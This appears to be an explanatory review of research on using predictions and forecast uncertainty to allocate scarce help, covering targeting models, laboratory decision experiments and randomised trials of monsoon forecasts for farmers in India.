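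Shrinkage also puts people with sparse records at a disadvantage. An applicant whose forecast error has a standard deviation of 20 would require a forecast of 150 to match B's expected need of 70. The agency may do better to collect more information about such people than to leave them in the middle of the list.

The formula depends on the spread of true need, which nobody observes directly. *Info-Gap Theory and the Optimizer's Curse* (2025), a set of lecture slides, describes this as the main problem with the method. If the agency wrongly assumes that true need has a standard deviation of 20 instead of 10, it will shrink the forecast of 80 only to 74.

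Empirical Bayes methods estimate the spread of true need from the whole population. In the example, forecasts have a variance of 200 and errors a variance of 100, which leaves 100 for true need. Walters (2024) reviews these methods for economists and applies them to schools in Boston and to discrimination by US employers. The simple formula also assumes bell curves, so it can shrink forecasts too much when a few people have exceptionally high need. Gu and Koenker (2023) use methods that depend less on that assumption.

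### Predicting for individuals or ranking areas

An agency can also skip individual predictions and send help to the worst-off schools or neighbourhoods. *Allocation Requires Prediction Only if Inequality Is Low* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2024) compares the two approaches in a simple model. Help costs the same for everyone and raises each person's welfare by the same amount, up to a ceiling, so people near the ceiling gain little. An agency that targets individuals first pays for predictions, then spends the rest of its budget on the people with the lowest welfare. An agency that targets areas uses statistics it already has, such as dropout rates, and starts with the worst-off area.

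Suppose 40% of people don't need help, and that this share varies evenly across areas, from 10% in the poorest to 70% in the richest. If an agency can afford to help a quarter of the population and chooses by area, it covers the poorest quarter, where the share runs from 10% to 25%, and wastes 17.5% of its spending. Perfect predictions of who needs help would eliminate this waste, but the agency would have to pay for them. Targeting individuals is therefore better only if the predictions cost less than 17.5% of the budget.

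| Share who don't need help, poorest to richest area | People the budget covers | Spending wasted by targeting areas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% to 70% | 5% | 11.5% |
| 10% to 70% | 25% | 17.5% |
| 10% to 70% | 50% | 25% |
| 30% to 50% | 25% | 32.5% |

Predictions are worth more when areas are alike, because location is then a poor guide to need. They are also worth more when the budget is large, because the agency has to expand into better-off areas, where it wastes more, and because a fixed price for predictions takes up a smaller share of the money.

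The general theorem measures inequality between areas with the Gini index, which is zero when all areas are equal. It also assumes that local staff can avoid most of the best-off people in each area. If staff leave out the best-off 30% of each area, and 40% of people overall don't need help, targeting areas is close to the best possible plan when the index is above about 0.50, unless the budget is very large. Between about 0.21 and 0.50, the same holds for smaller budgets. Below 0.21, targeting areas is sure to be the better choice only if predictions are expensive. The areas that range from 10% to 70% have an index of 0.25.

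The researchers illustrated this with household incomes in US school districts, assuming that predictions cost 20% of the budget and that the budget covered half the districts. Targeting districts did better in greater Los Angeles and New York State, while targeting individuals did better in Utah, where inequality between districts was about a quarter of New York's. These results depend on the assumed 20%, and an agency that already holds good records might pay far less.

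Jacobsen and Kohli (2026), in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, object that the model assumes the agency must pay for individual predictions but local staff can identify the better-off people in each area for free. They assume instead that everyone in a chosen area gets help, as in the table above. In their model, targeting areas still does better than targeting individuals when inequality is high, budgets are small or data are expensive. But it gives nothing to people in need who live in better-off areas, and comparisons of total welfare do not show whether that is fair.

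### Better predictions or more places

An agency with extra money could improve its predictions or help more people. In *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) compare these options for programmes that screen people to find those in greatest need. They measure success by the share of the worst-off group that the programme screens, and treat screening someone outside the group as harmless.

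In their theoretical model, outcomes and prediction errors follow bell curves, and prediction quality is measured by a single number, R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the predictions explain. The table applies the model to a programme trying to identify the worst-off fifth of the population.

| People screened | R² | Share of the worst-off fifth reached |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 0.25 | 44% |
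| 20% | 0.45 | 54% |
| 40% | 0.25 | 69% |

Raising capacity by twenty points gains about 2.4 times as much as raising R² by twenty points, from 0.25 to 0.45. The researchers call this the **prediction-access ratio**. The agency should add capacity if doing so costs less than 2.4 times as much as the better predictions. It would have to screen twice as many people, which may be expensive, but raising R² that much may not be possible at any price.

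For small improvements of equal size, they prove that the ratio is at least 1 when R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, the target group is between 3% and 50% of the population, and the programme screens no more people than the group contains. Better predictions are most valuable when R² is near zero or one. Near zero, even a crude model is much better than a lottery. Near one, if capacity matches the size of the group, better predictions correct the last few mistakes.

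They then tested these results on German records covering 274,515 jobseekers and 553,980 spells of unemployment. They trained a gradient-boosted tree model on spells that began in 2010 and 2011 to predict how long each person would stay unemployed. Its predictions had an R² of 0.15 on spells that began in 2015. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the German definition of long-term unemployment.

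Screening the tenth of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells would have reached 28% of the long-term unemployed, and screening a quarter would have reached 56%. To reach 75%, the employment service would have had to screen about 40% of all jobseekers, 25 percentage points more than the target group's share. For this model, raising the share screened by ten points generally reached more of the long-term unemployed than raising R² by ten points, except when the service already screened a large share of jobseekers.

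A decision tree that fits on one sheet of paper reached only 1% to 8% fewer of the people at risk than the complex model. A service could make up the difference by screening a few more people, and caseworkers could explain the tree.

The test's design limits how far these results apply. The researchers simulated better predictions by shrinking every error by the same proportion, whereas new data might help mainly with the hardest cases. They also assumed that screening the wrong person does no harm. This is reasonable for an interview, but a housing agency that gives a flat to the wrong person has one fewer flat for someone else.

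### The cost of waiting

Predictions usually improve as records build up, so an agency may want to wait before choosing whom to help. *The Hidden Cost of Waiting for Accurate Predictions* (Shirali, Procaccia and Abebe, 2025) models this choice. Each person has a fixed chance of failing in every period, for example by dropping out of school or losing their home, and anyone who fails leaves the pool before the agency can help. The agency sees occasional warning signs from those who remain, and ranks these people by how many they have shown.

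The prediction for each person improves over time, but the ranking of people can get worse because those at highest risk, who are the easiest to spot, tend to leave the group first. The agency must then rank people who are harder to tell apart.

Losing people early also reduces the benefit of a perfect ranking. Suppose a school has 20 pupils with a 40% chance of dropping out each year and 80 pupils with a 5% chance. It has 20 places on a four-year programme that always prevents dropout.

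| Plan | Dropouts prevented over four years |
| --- | --- |
| Start now, with a list that finds 12 of the 20 high-risk pupils | 12 |
| Start now, with a lottery | 6.4 |
| Wait two years, then use a perfect list | 5.9 |

After two years, only about 7 of the 20 high-risk pupils are still in school, so even a lottery at the start does slightly better than waiting. Holding back cylinders helped in the two-district example because a late cylinder did as much good as an early one.

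The researchers prove that waiting past a certain date cannot help, and that this date comes earlier when risks are more unequal or the budget is larger. For help that always works, the date is halfway through the programme plus a number of extra periods. If the budget covers one person in ten, there are at least eight extra periods, so the proof does not rule out any date for a school that checks its pupils once a year for four years. The simulations are more informative for short programmes. Using dropout risks estimated from a US study that began in 1988, the researchers found that a larger budget moved the best spending plan earlier. When they varied the distribution of risks, more unequal risks also moved the best plan earlier.

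### Protecting recipients' privacy

Targeting individuals requires personal data, and who gets help can also reveal private information. For example, neighbours who learn that someone receives an anti-poverty grant can infer that the person is poor. Jacobsen and Kohli study the drawbacks of preventing such leaks with **differential privacy**, a mathematical guarantee that changing one person's data would barely change what an algorithm releases.

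When the agency targets areas, it protects people's privacy by adding random noise to each area's statistics before ranking the areas. At a privacy setting of 0.5 on Jacobsen and Kohli's scale, the noise in the share of well-off people has a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points in an area of 1,000 people and 5 points in an area of 20. When the agency targets individuals, it tells each person only their own result, and the privacy guarantee limits what everyone else's results reveal about that person.

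In both cases, the loss from protecting privacy becomes negligible relative to the size of the programme as the programme grows. Privacy protection therefore barely affects the choice between targeting individuals and targeting areas in a large programme, though it could matter in small villages.

The cost of measuring need has a much larger effect. In the example with areas from 10% to 70% and a budget for a quarter of the population, Jacobsen and Kohli's worst-case bounds imply that targeting areas is better if surveying one person costs more than about 11% of the aid per person. If a survey costs as much as the aid, targeting areas is always better.

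### Objections to ranking people

The main argument for prediction is that it gets scarce help to more of the people who need it. Even the German model, which explained only 15% of the variation, reached almost three times as many of the long-term unemployed as a lottery for the same number of places would have.

Critics point out that many life outcomes are hard to predict by any method. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt cite a 2020 scientific collaboration led by Matthew Salganik, which found that individual outcomes were hard to forecast even with abundant data. The German results weaken this objection, because a ranking can beat a lottery even if most of its individual predictions are poor. The objection is stronger when a mistake means someone loses a home rather than an interview. It applies less to targeting areas, because much of the unpredictable variation between people averages out across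 an area.

The people at greatest risk may not be those who would benefit most from help. Shirali and his co-authors mention a study of Wisconsin schools in which warnings about dropout risk were accurate but led to little improvement. Some critics therefore want agencies to predict the effect of help instead of the level of need. This requires evidence of what happened to similar people with and without help, which an agency's own records may not provide.

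Other critics reject this use of prediction on principle. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, cited by Jacobsen and Kohli, question whether decisions based on predictions about individuals are legitimate. Raviv, cited by Shirali and his co-authors, found that citizens object more to algorithms that make inferences about individuals than to those that make inferences about groups. One reply is that an agency with 100 places and 1,000 applicants must choose somehow, and that a rule such as "disabled veterans first" also ranks people. If the agency publishes its ranking criteria, applicants can at least see and challenge them.

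This reply assumes that the number of places cannot change. Shirali and his co-authors suggest that asking why resources are scarce, and how to increase them, may achieve more than identifying recipients more efficiently. This might be practical for a service that, as in the German figures, already has to screen 40% of jobseekers to reach three-quarters of those at risk. It could compare the cost of screening the other 60% with the cost of building, maintaining and defending a ranking.

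## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers test whether real people, rather than the simulated planners in the replays, decide better when they can see a forecast's uncertainty. They invent a decision, show different groups different versions of the same forecast, and usually pay participants according to their choices.

### Whether to salt the roads

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, asked 51 students at Pennsylvania State University to run a company that salts roads. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night. If the company didn't salt and the temperature fell below freezing, it paid a penalty of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens, depending on the day. Under the cost-loss rule, a student should salt if the chance of freezing was above 10% on a Wednesday, when the penalty was 10,000 tokens, or above 50% on a Saturday,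 when it was 2,000. Each student played three games of 30 nights, starting each with 30,000 tokens, and received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens left in one game picked at random.

All the students saw the same point forecasts, but some also learned how uncertain each one was.

| Information besides the point forecast | Students | Expected profit per game (tokens) | Variance of profit (millions) | Actual profit per game (tokens) |
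| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average error over all nights (2°F) | 17 | 14,180 | 46.4 | 14,530 |
| Standard error for that night | 19 | 15,590 | 32.0 | 14,530 |
| Standard error and probability of freezing for that night | 15 | 15,840 | 33.8 | 14,690 |

Students who knew how uncertain each night's forecast was made choices worth 10% to 12% more on average, with less risk. Also giving them the probability of freezing made no statistically significant difference, although the cost-loss rule requires that probability.

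Expected profit is a better measure of the decisions than actual profit because it averages over all the temperatures that could have occurred. Actual profits were almost identical, so a road manager who compared the accounts after 90 nights would have seen no benefit from the extra information. The gain was largest in the first game, when more nights were close to freezing. In that game, a student who salted whenever the forecast was within 2°F of freezing would have departed from the best rule on 6 nights out of 30, compared with 2 and 3 nights in the later games. The forecasts were also perfectly calibrated by design, which real forecasts rarely are.

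Susan Joslyn and colleagues at the University of Washington ran a series of similar experiments in which participants had a limited budget for salting roads. *Communicating Weather Uncertainty* (Grounds, 2016), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Joslyn, reviews the earlier results and adds three studies. People who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions than people who saw only a temperature, and their advantage grew as the forecasts became less accurate. The most common mistake was not salting when the risk justified it.

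People who received only advice on whether to salt roads chose no better than people who saw only the temperature, but advice together with the probability did improve decisions. Hospital software that recommends an order without showing the forecast behind it may therefore be less useful than software that shows both. In Grounds's own studies, people who were better with numbers made better use of the probabilities, but showing probabilities did not substantially harm any group.

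In *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, Savelli and Joslyn (2013) ran three experiments in which people estimated temperatures and decided whether to take precautions. Participants who saw prediction intervals were more decisive and better at spotting unreliable forecasts than those who saw a single number.

### How much to make or order

Prediction intervals did not help in a task closer to the oxygen order. In *Do forecasts expressed as prediction intervals improve production planning decisions?* (Goodwin, Önkal and Thomson, 2010), participants set production levels to meet the next week's demand for a series of products. For some participants, each unit of shortfall cost twice as much as each unit of surplus, and for others the reverse. Each participant saw a point forecast, a 50% prediction interval or a 95% prediction interval.

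The intervals did not improve decisions, and they made participants less likely to adjust production for the unequal costs. One possible reason is that neither interval marks the best quantity, so participants had to guess how far along the interval to go. With costs of two to one, the best choice is the 0.67 or the 0.33 quantile, but a 50% interval ends at the 0.75 and 0.25 quantiles, and a 95% interval ends much further out.

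Goodwin and his co-authors suggest a simple heuristic and find that people who applied it to 85% intervals would make nearly optimal decisions. One rule consistent with this result is to choose the order that minimises the worst loss within the interval, as the oxygen manager did when she had only an interval. If each unit of shortage causes twice the loss of each unit of surplus, that order is two-thirds of the way up the interval. Her 85% interval runs from 71 to 129, so she would order 110, one more than the best order.

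| Shortage cost to surplus cost | Best order | Rule with 50% interval | Rule with 85% interval | Rule with 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 1 | 109 | 104 | 110 | 113 |
| 4 to 1 | 117 | 108 | 117 | 124 |
| 9 to 1 | 126 | 111 | 123 | 131 |

For a bell curve, the rule is exact with an 80% interval when the costs are two to one, an 84% interval at four to one and an 89% interval at nine to one. An 85% interval is therefore a good compromise for moderate cost ratios. A 50% interval puts the result too close to the mean, and a 95% interval puts it too far away.

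People also struggle when they know the whole distribution. *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution* (Schweitzer and Cachon, 2000) reports two experiments in which participants chose how much stock to order for a single selling season. Participants ordered too few high-profit products and too many low-profit ones. In both cases, their orders deviated from the best quantity towards average demand, which later researchers call the **pull-to-center effect**.

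If the oxygen manager made this mistake and went only halfway from the mean to the best order, she would order 108 cylinders, just as she did with the overconfident forecast. The canteen manager would order too many meals.

The MS Replication Project, which repeats experiments from the journal *Management Science*, reproduced the effect in a preregistered study with students at Cornell University and the University of Texas at Dallas. Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for "Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem"*, report that in 2008 Bolton and Katok found the effect persists over 100 rounds, when participants have only three order sizes to choose from, and when they see how the orders they did not choose would have done.

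Researchers disagree about what causes the pull-to-center effect. *Newsvendor "Pull-to-Center" Effect* explains individual orders with a model in which people learn from recent results and choose with some randomness. *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered* (2014) found that the effect describes group averages but not individuals, who differ widely. Adding the same number of units to everyone's order would therefore make some people's orders worse.

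In the basic newsvendor problem, a wider spread of demand should raise orders for high-margin products and lower them for low-margin ones. In *Newsvendor Decisions under Stochastic and Strategic Uncertainties* (2025), however, where participants also set prices, greater uncertainty significantly reduced orders at low margins but had no significant effect at high margins. Hospital oxygen resembles a high-margin product, because running short does more harm than having some left over. If managers behave like these participants, they may hold too little extra stock when the forecast is least certain.

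### How to draw the uncertainty

Readers can interpret the same forecast interval differently. When Savelli and Joslyn drew intervals as graphics, some participants read the two ends as the day's high and low temperatures. Almost nobody made this mistake when the interval appeared only as text, and the graphics had no advantage over text. Interpretations vary even more when forecasts use words without numbers. Grounds cites research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from about 50% to 100%, and "possible" to mean anything from 0% to 100%.

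A **quantile dotplot** avoids some of these problems by drawing a distribution as a small number of equally likely dots. With 20 dots, each stands for a 5% chance. A manager can order the 0.8 quantile by leaving four dots above her order, even if she doesn't know what a quantile is.

In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, Padilla, Powell and colleagues (2021) used dotplots to show 90 online workers a forecast of the night's lowest temperature, and asked them whether to send blankets to alpaca farmers in Peru. Sending blankets cost 1,000 dollars from a budget of 48,000 for 48 nights, and failing to send them on a freezing night cost 6,000. Workers earned a bonus of 15 cents for every 1,000 dollars left. The best strategy was to send blankets when the chance of freezing was above one in six, which meant when at least four dots were at or below 32°F.

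With the dots alone, people took more risk than this rule allows. They became more cautious when a label reported the forecasters' confidence, and more cautious than the rule requires when that confidence was low. In a second experiment with 90 people, participants also became more cautious as the dots spread out, which is the right direction.

Everyone in these experiments saw dotplots, so the results do not show that dotplots work better than text, although Padilla and colleagues cite earlier studies in which dotplots led to better decisions than intervals, density curves or text. Participants always saw the unlabelled forecasts before the ones with confidence labels, so practice may explain some of the change.

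Planners often see several forecasts at once. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) adapted the alpaca task to study this, setting the penalty at 5,000 so that people should send blankets when the chance of freezing is at least 20%. Participants practised on single forecasts, then saw several that they had to treat as reliable. The first experiment had 156 participants and used seven forecasts spread evenly across a range. Some participants saw all seven curves, and others saw only a band marking the outer limits. Both groups acted as if they put about three-quarters of the weight on the coldest forecast and a quarter on the warmest.

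In the second experiment, 142 people saw 20 forecasts, 19 close together and one far away. When the 19 were at the cold end, most people seem to have ignored the warm outlier. When the 19 were at the warm end, people gave the cold outlier some weight on average, but about 39% of them largely ignored it. A health office that looks at many similar models might likewise dismiss the one that predicts a surge, even if the others give similar forecasts only because they use the same data.

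The order of the forecasts can also matter. In *Effects of Forecast Order, Cost, and Risk on Decision Making*, Matzen, Stites and colleagues asked 192 online workers to decide whether to shut off a power line before high winds could start a wildfire. They could reveal up to 20 wind forecasts one at a time. When forecasts were free, people usually looked at five or six, and the order had little effect. When each extra forecast cost one cent, many people decided after seeing only the first, and those who saw an extreme forecast first made worse decisions.

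### Prediction sets as advice

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered trial of whether conformal prediction sets help people choose among possible answers. It had 450 paid participants, 50 for each combination of three labelling tasks and three conditions. Some participants had no help, some saw the model's three most likely labels, and some saw a conformal set, which was larger when the model was less sure. The researchers matched the coverage of the two kinds of list.

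The table gives effect sizes as the difference between group averages divided by the typical spread between participants. An effect of 0.5 is considered medium and 0.8 large.

| Task | Average labels in the conformal set | Accuracy of the model alone | Effect of conformal sets against no help | Effect against three fixed labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Naming objects in briefly shown photos | 1.7 | 83% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
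| Identifying emotions in online comments | 2.5 | 67% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Classifying names in sentences | 1.8 | 91% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The sets helped most when they contained a single label. But on the emotion and name tasks, the model's top answer was right more often than people were, even with help. On the emotion task, people with conformal sets were right 59% of the time, while the model alone was right 67% of the time. An organisation with only these two tasks would have done better to use the model's answers directly.

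Zhang and Kamali (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, found a smaller benefit in a large online experiment. On easy images, people who saw conformal sets did no better than people who saw the model's top answer or a fixed-length list, and sometimes did worse. The sets had some advantage on images unlike those the model had trained on, especially when the sets were small. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because Cresswell's group did not compare the sets with a single top answer.

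Neither study asked anyone to choose a quantity, so they provide little evidence about oxygen orders. Hullman and colleagues add that readers sometimes assume a set's average coverage applies to the individual case. A doctor with an unusual patient could therefore trust a set too much.

### How much could a display have helped?

A small difference between two displays may mean that neither is any good, or that the task left little room for improvement. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, separate these by calculating two scores for an imaginary participant who makes perfect use of the available information:

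- The **rational baseline** is the best average score without looking at the display, knowing only how often each outcome occurs in the experiment.
- The **rational benchmark** is the best average score after reading the display perfectly.

The display can add at most the difference between the average scores of someone who ignores it and someone who uses it perfectly. Wu and colleagues give an invented example in which the forecast low is always 5°C but its standard deviation is 2, 3, 4 or 5 degrees. Participants lose 10 points for salting unnecessarily and 100 for failing to salt on a freezing night. Someone who ignores the display should never salt, and loses 7.96 points a night on average. Someone who uses it perfectly salts only on the two most uncertain kinds of night, and loses 5.69. If participants earn a dollar minus one cent for each point lost, using the display perfectly raises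 their pay from 92.0 to 94.3 cents, which is hardly worth the effort.

They found the same weakness in a prize-winning study of bus arrival times. With one kind of dotplot, half of people's decisions earned more than 95% of the best possible payoff. But a person who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned 90% to 96% of that payoff, depending on the scenario.

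The alpaca task does better on this measure. Over the 18 nights with single forecasts in the 2025 version, someone who ignored the forecasts would send blankets every night and spend 18,000 dollars. Someone who followed the 20% rule exactly would spend about 11,300 on average. Sarma and colleagues estimated that people switched to sending blankets at about 31% instead. Someone who switched exactly at 31% would spend at most about 12,000, giving up only about a tenth of the possible saving. Real participants did not switch so sharply and would have given up more.

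Goodwin and colleagues' production task left less room for improvement. If demand follows a bell curve and producing too little costs twice as much per unit as producing too much, or the reverse, then producing the mean demand costs on average only about 10% more than producing the best quantity. This might help explain why the intervals did not improve decisions, but it does not explain why they weakened participants' response to unequal costs.

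Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that a study can call people's choices biased only if it gave them enough information to work out the best choice. Participants need to know the possible actions, how the researchers will score their choices, and how the display relates to the outcome. Of 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI advice, 39 concluded that people decided badly, but only 10 of those 39 gave participants this information in at least one condition.

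By this standard, the salting and newsvendor experiments are fairly strong, because they stated the costs and described the uncertainty. The forecaster-confidence labels in the blanket task are weaker, because "low confidence" does not correspond to any particular probability. Sarma and colleagues deliberately did not score the decisions people made with several forecasts, because scoring them would have required deciding how likely each forecast was to be right. Their results therefore describe how people weigh competing forecasts without evaluating how well they do it.

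### Why the tasks give different answers

Yes-or-no decisions seem to be easier than choosing a quantity. On many nights in the salting game the answer is obvious, and on the others a rough sense of the risk is often enough. Someone ordering stock has to turn a distribution and two costs into a particular quantile. The newsvendor participants knew the distribution and still ordered badly, so giving them more information about uncertainty would probably not have fixed the problem. It may help more to show them the target quantile, or the order that the costs imply, alongside the forecast.

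Telling people the costs is not enough either. Sarma's participants knew both costs, yet about 70% of those whose threshold the researchers could identify acted only when the chance was above 20%. One participant described waiting for 40% as the cautious choice. Real planners often have no agreed costs, so they may find these decisions harder than the participants did.

Most participants were students or online workers rather than people who place orders for a living. Roulston and colleagues defend using students as a reasonable first step, since their success at least shows that non-specialists can use the information. *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* argues that experience reduces the drift of orders towards average demand. But professional training does not guarantee that people read probabilities correctly. Padilla and colleagues cite a study in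 which 79% of gynaecologists misjudged a patient's chance of having breast cancer from standard percentages. After they learned to restate the percentages as counts, such as 1 woman in 100, 87% answered correctly. A hospital could try training its supply managers in the same way before paying for a new display.

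## Randomised trials in the field

A farmer who misjudges a forecast can lose a harvest, a larger loss than the tokens at stake in a laboratory game. To measure the effects of forecasts outside the laboratory, researchers give one to a randomly chosen group, withhold it from another and compare the outcomes. Random choice makes the groups alike on average in everything else, such as wealth, soil and skill. But many trials give people money, advice or a new decision rule along with the forecast, so the comparison shows only the effect of the whole package.

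### Monsoon forecasts in Telangana

Farmers who depend on the monsoon must choose their crops and buy seed before they know when the rains will start. Burlig, Jina and colleagues (2025), in *Beliefs, forecasts, and investments*, tested a forecast of the start date in 250 villages in Telangana, a state in southern India, during the 2022 season. They offered the forecast in 100 villages and nothing in another 100. In the remaining 50 they offered insurance that would pay up to about $190 if the monsoon came late. They assigned whole villages to each group and kept the villages some distance apart so that farmers without the forecast would not hear it from neighbours. More than 85% of farmers offered the forecast or insurance accepted it.

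The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research issues the forecast about 40 days before the rains, early enough for farmers to change crops or rent more land. Surveyors told farmers that the forecast had been within a week of the true start in 37 of the past 50 years, including all of the last ten. They then said that rain was likely to start between 11 and 19 June, pause, and become continuous after 29 June. Farmers learned about the uncertainty from the range of dates and the track record, but did not receive a probability for each possible date.

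Each farmer gave the researchers a full probability distribution for the start of the monsoon by placing ten beans on a calendar divided into periods of about two weeks, with more beans where they thought the start more likely. Some expected the monsoon up to four weeks earlier than others. A few weeks after the forecast, beliefs in the forecast villages were about seven days from the actual start on average, against ten in the comparison villages, a 26% smaller gap. Farmers shifted their beliefs only part of the way towards the forecast, which is sensible because it is wrong in about one year out of four.

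The forecast predicted an ordinary monsoon. This was good news for farmers who expected late rains, which shorten the growing season, and bad news for those who expected early ones. Burlig and colleagues split the farmers into thirds by their prior beliefs and compared each third with farmers in the comparison villages who held similar beliefs.

| Farmers had expected | The forecast was | Land cultivated | Spending on inputs | Share planting a cash crop |
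| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An early monsoon | Bad news | 22% less | 9% less | 1.5 points more |
| An ordinary monsoon | No news | 3% less | 4% less | 4.5 points more |
| A late monsoon | Good news | 21% more | 31% more | 17 points more |

The 22% cut in land, the 31% rise in spending and the 17-point rise in cash crops are unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for the 21% rise in land is borderline, and chance could easily explain the other changes. The increases and cuts roughly cancel when averaged over all farmers, so without data on what farmers expected, the forecast would have appeared to have almost no effect.

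The insurance villages help separate the effects of information and financial protection. Insurance led farmers who expected an early or ordinary monsoon to invest more, but had no clear effect on those who expected a late one. It therefore led over-optimistic farmers to spend more, while the forecast led such farmers to plant less.

The effects on income are much less certain, partly because floods hit many of the villages in July. Among farmers who had good news and planted more, farm profit fell by an estimated $65, with a 95% range from a fall of about $740 to a rise of about $610. When the researchers kept only the 46% of farmers who reported no flood losses, the estimate became a rise of $498, but the range still ran from a fall of about $520 to a rise of about $1,510. They had not planned this analysis in advance.

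Across all the forecast villages, food consumption per person was 7% higher, and an index of economic well-being rose by 0.06 standard deviations. Both results are barely statistically significant at the 5% level, and the food result is no longer significant once the researchers correct for the number of outcomes they examined. The trial gives strong evidence that farmers act on a forecast and weaker evidence that they end up better off.

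It also covers only one season, in which the forecast was right. A farmer who rents extra land because of a wrong forecast could do worse than one who ignored it, and a single season with a correct forecast cannot show how often that happens or how much worse the farmer would do.

### What happens after a wrong forecast

Surendra, Cole and Harigaya (2025), in *Weathering Climate Change*, studied how forecast errors affect farmers' trust. They worked with a phone service that gave more than 27,000 coffee farmers in Karnataka, in southern India, the expected rainfall over the next five days. Some farmers heard only an amount of rain, and others also heard its probability. The researchers treated the errors as a natural experiment because luck largely determines which farmers receive a wrong forecast.

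After a false alarm, in which the service predicted rain that did not fall, farmers were 15% less likely to answer the next call. This happened whether or not the forecast included a probability. The effect was 36% smaller among farmers whose first few forecasts had been accurate.

False alarms can reduce farmers' trust even when the probabilities are accurate, since dry weather follows a calibrated 70% forecast of rain three times in ten. The researchers therefore tested whether an explanation would help. Among 391 villages that received probabilities, they randomly chose some to receive extra calls on how to interpret them. The calls reduced the loss of trust after false alarms but also made farmers 3% less likely to engage with the service overall, probably because they grew tired of the calls. A planner who sets a low threshold for warnings should consider that each false alarm can lose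 farmers' attention as well as prompt unnecessary action.

The farmers were willing to pay an average of about 26 rupees ($0.30) a month for the service, and the researchers estimate that delivering it to 50,000 farmers would cost 8 rupees each. The experiment measured use of the forecasts, not harvests or income.

Farmers also seem to learn which forecasts are worth following. Rosenzweig and Udry, in *Forecasting Profitability*, found that Indian farmers adjusted their planting more in response to the government's monsoon forecast in areas where it had been more skilful, and ignored it where it had no skill. The forecasts were not randomly assigned, so other differences between the areas may explain part of the pattern.

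### AI forecasts for 38 million farmers

In 2025, India's agriculture ministry sent about 38 million farmers in 13 states weekly text messages with AI-based forecasts of when the monsoon would start locally. In *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) explain how they built the forecasts by combining two AI weather models, from Google and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, with a statistical model of what a farmer would already expect.

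The statistical model takes the monsoon's start dates in past years and removes those that have already gone by. In one region, for example, the chance that the monsoon starts in the week after 26 June is 9%, based on past records. If a farmer has seen no lasting rain by 26 June, the earlier dates are ruled out and the chance rises to 42%. It follows from these figures that the rains had already started by 26 June in about four out of five past years (0.09/0.42 is 0.21, the share of years with a later start).

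How good the forecast looks depends on the baseline. Over the seasons from 2000 to 2024, the combined model's probabilities one week ahead scored about 25% better than the fixed historical record, but only about 15% better than the model that updates as the season goes on. The advantage shrank at longer lead times but lasted out to four weeks. At those longer lead times, the AI models on their own did not reliably beat what a farmer could work out from the date and by watching the sky, so the researchers did not send out those models' raw forecasts.

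The researchers chose to send probabilities because farmers face different costs. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the first rains will stop and the seedlings will die. A family with no other income may wait, while a neighbour with a salaried job may plant at once. Both are following the cost-loss rule, but with different thresholds. If the researchers had sent only "the monsoon will not start yet", they would have made the choice for both of them. They also held focus groups with farmers to make the wording easier to follow.

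The national rollout had no comparison group without forecasts, but it included an experiment in the state of Odisha, which Precision Development's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes. Officials randomly assigned 57 blocks (subdivisions of a district) to receive recorded voice calls as well as text messages, and 61 to receive only the texts. Surveyors then phoned 2,058 farmers to ask whether they remembered and understood the forecasts, and what they planted. Since both groups received the forecast, the experiment could measure only what the voice calls added. The effect of the forecast itself could be larger than any difference between the two groups.

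Aitken and colleagues argue that researchers should judge forecasts by whether farmers change their decisions, rather than by a single season's yields or profits. A cautious farmer who hears that drought is likely might buy hardy seed that yields less in a normal year. If the drought doesn't come, the forecast will seem to have cost the farmer money, even though the seed was reasonable insurance. Decisions are also easier to measure. In Telangana, the changes in planting were clear but the changes in profit were not. However, this approach works only if farmers understand the forecast and its probabilities are right. An overconfident forecast would also change decisions, possibly for the worse.

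Some accounts credit AI with more than these trials can show. *How AI Weather Forecasts Are Transforming Farming In Telangana* (Kulkarni, 2026) cites the World Bank's 2026 World Development Report as saying that an AI forecasting system helped small farmers in the state save as much as $560. The figure matches an earlier summary of the 2022 trial, *Long-Range Forecasts as Climate Adaptation*, which reported that net savings rose by more than $560 among farmers who had received bad news. That trial used a statistical forecast. The October 2025 version of the study gives an average gain in net savings of $184 across all farmers, with a range from a loss of about $100 to a gain of about $470.

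Even so, the programmes are growing quickly. India's weather office launched its own AI monsoon model in May 2026 (Mukherjee, *IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model*, 2026). In September, the OpenAI Foundation committed $60 million to help bring AI forecasts of weather and crop disease to 100 million farmers within three years (*AI forecasting for smallholder farmers*, 2026).

The foundation cites three randomised trials as evidence. One is the Telangana trial. Another, *The impact of digital agricultural extension service* (Cole, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025), randomised 13,675 rice farmers in Odisha, but it tested a phone service that gives farming advice, so it cannot isolate the effect of a forecast. In the third, by Rudder and Viviano in Pakistan, farmers who received forecasts were less likely to irrigate or spray pesticide when heavy rain was on the way, according to a summary by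 the Innovation Commission (2025).

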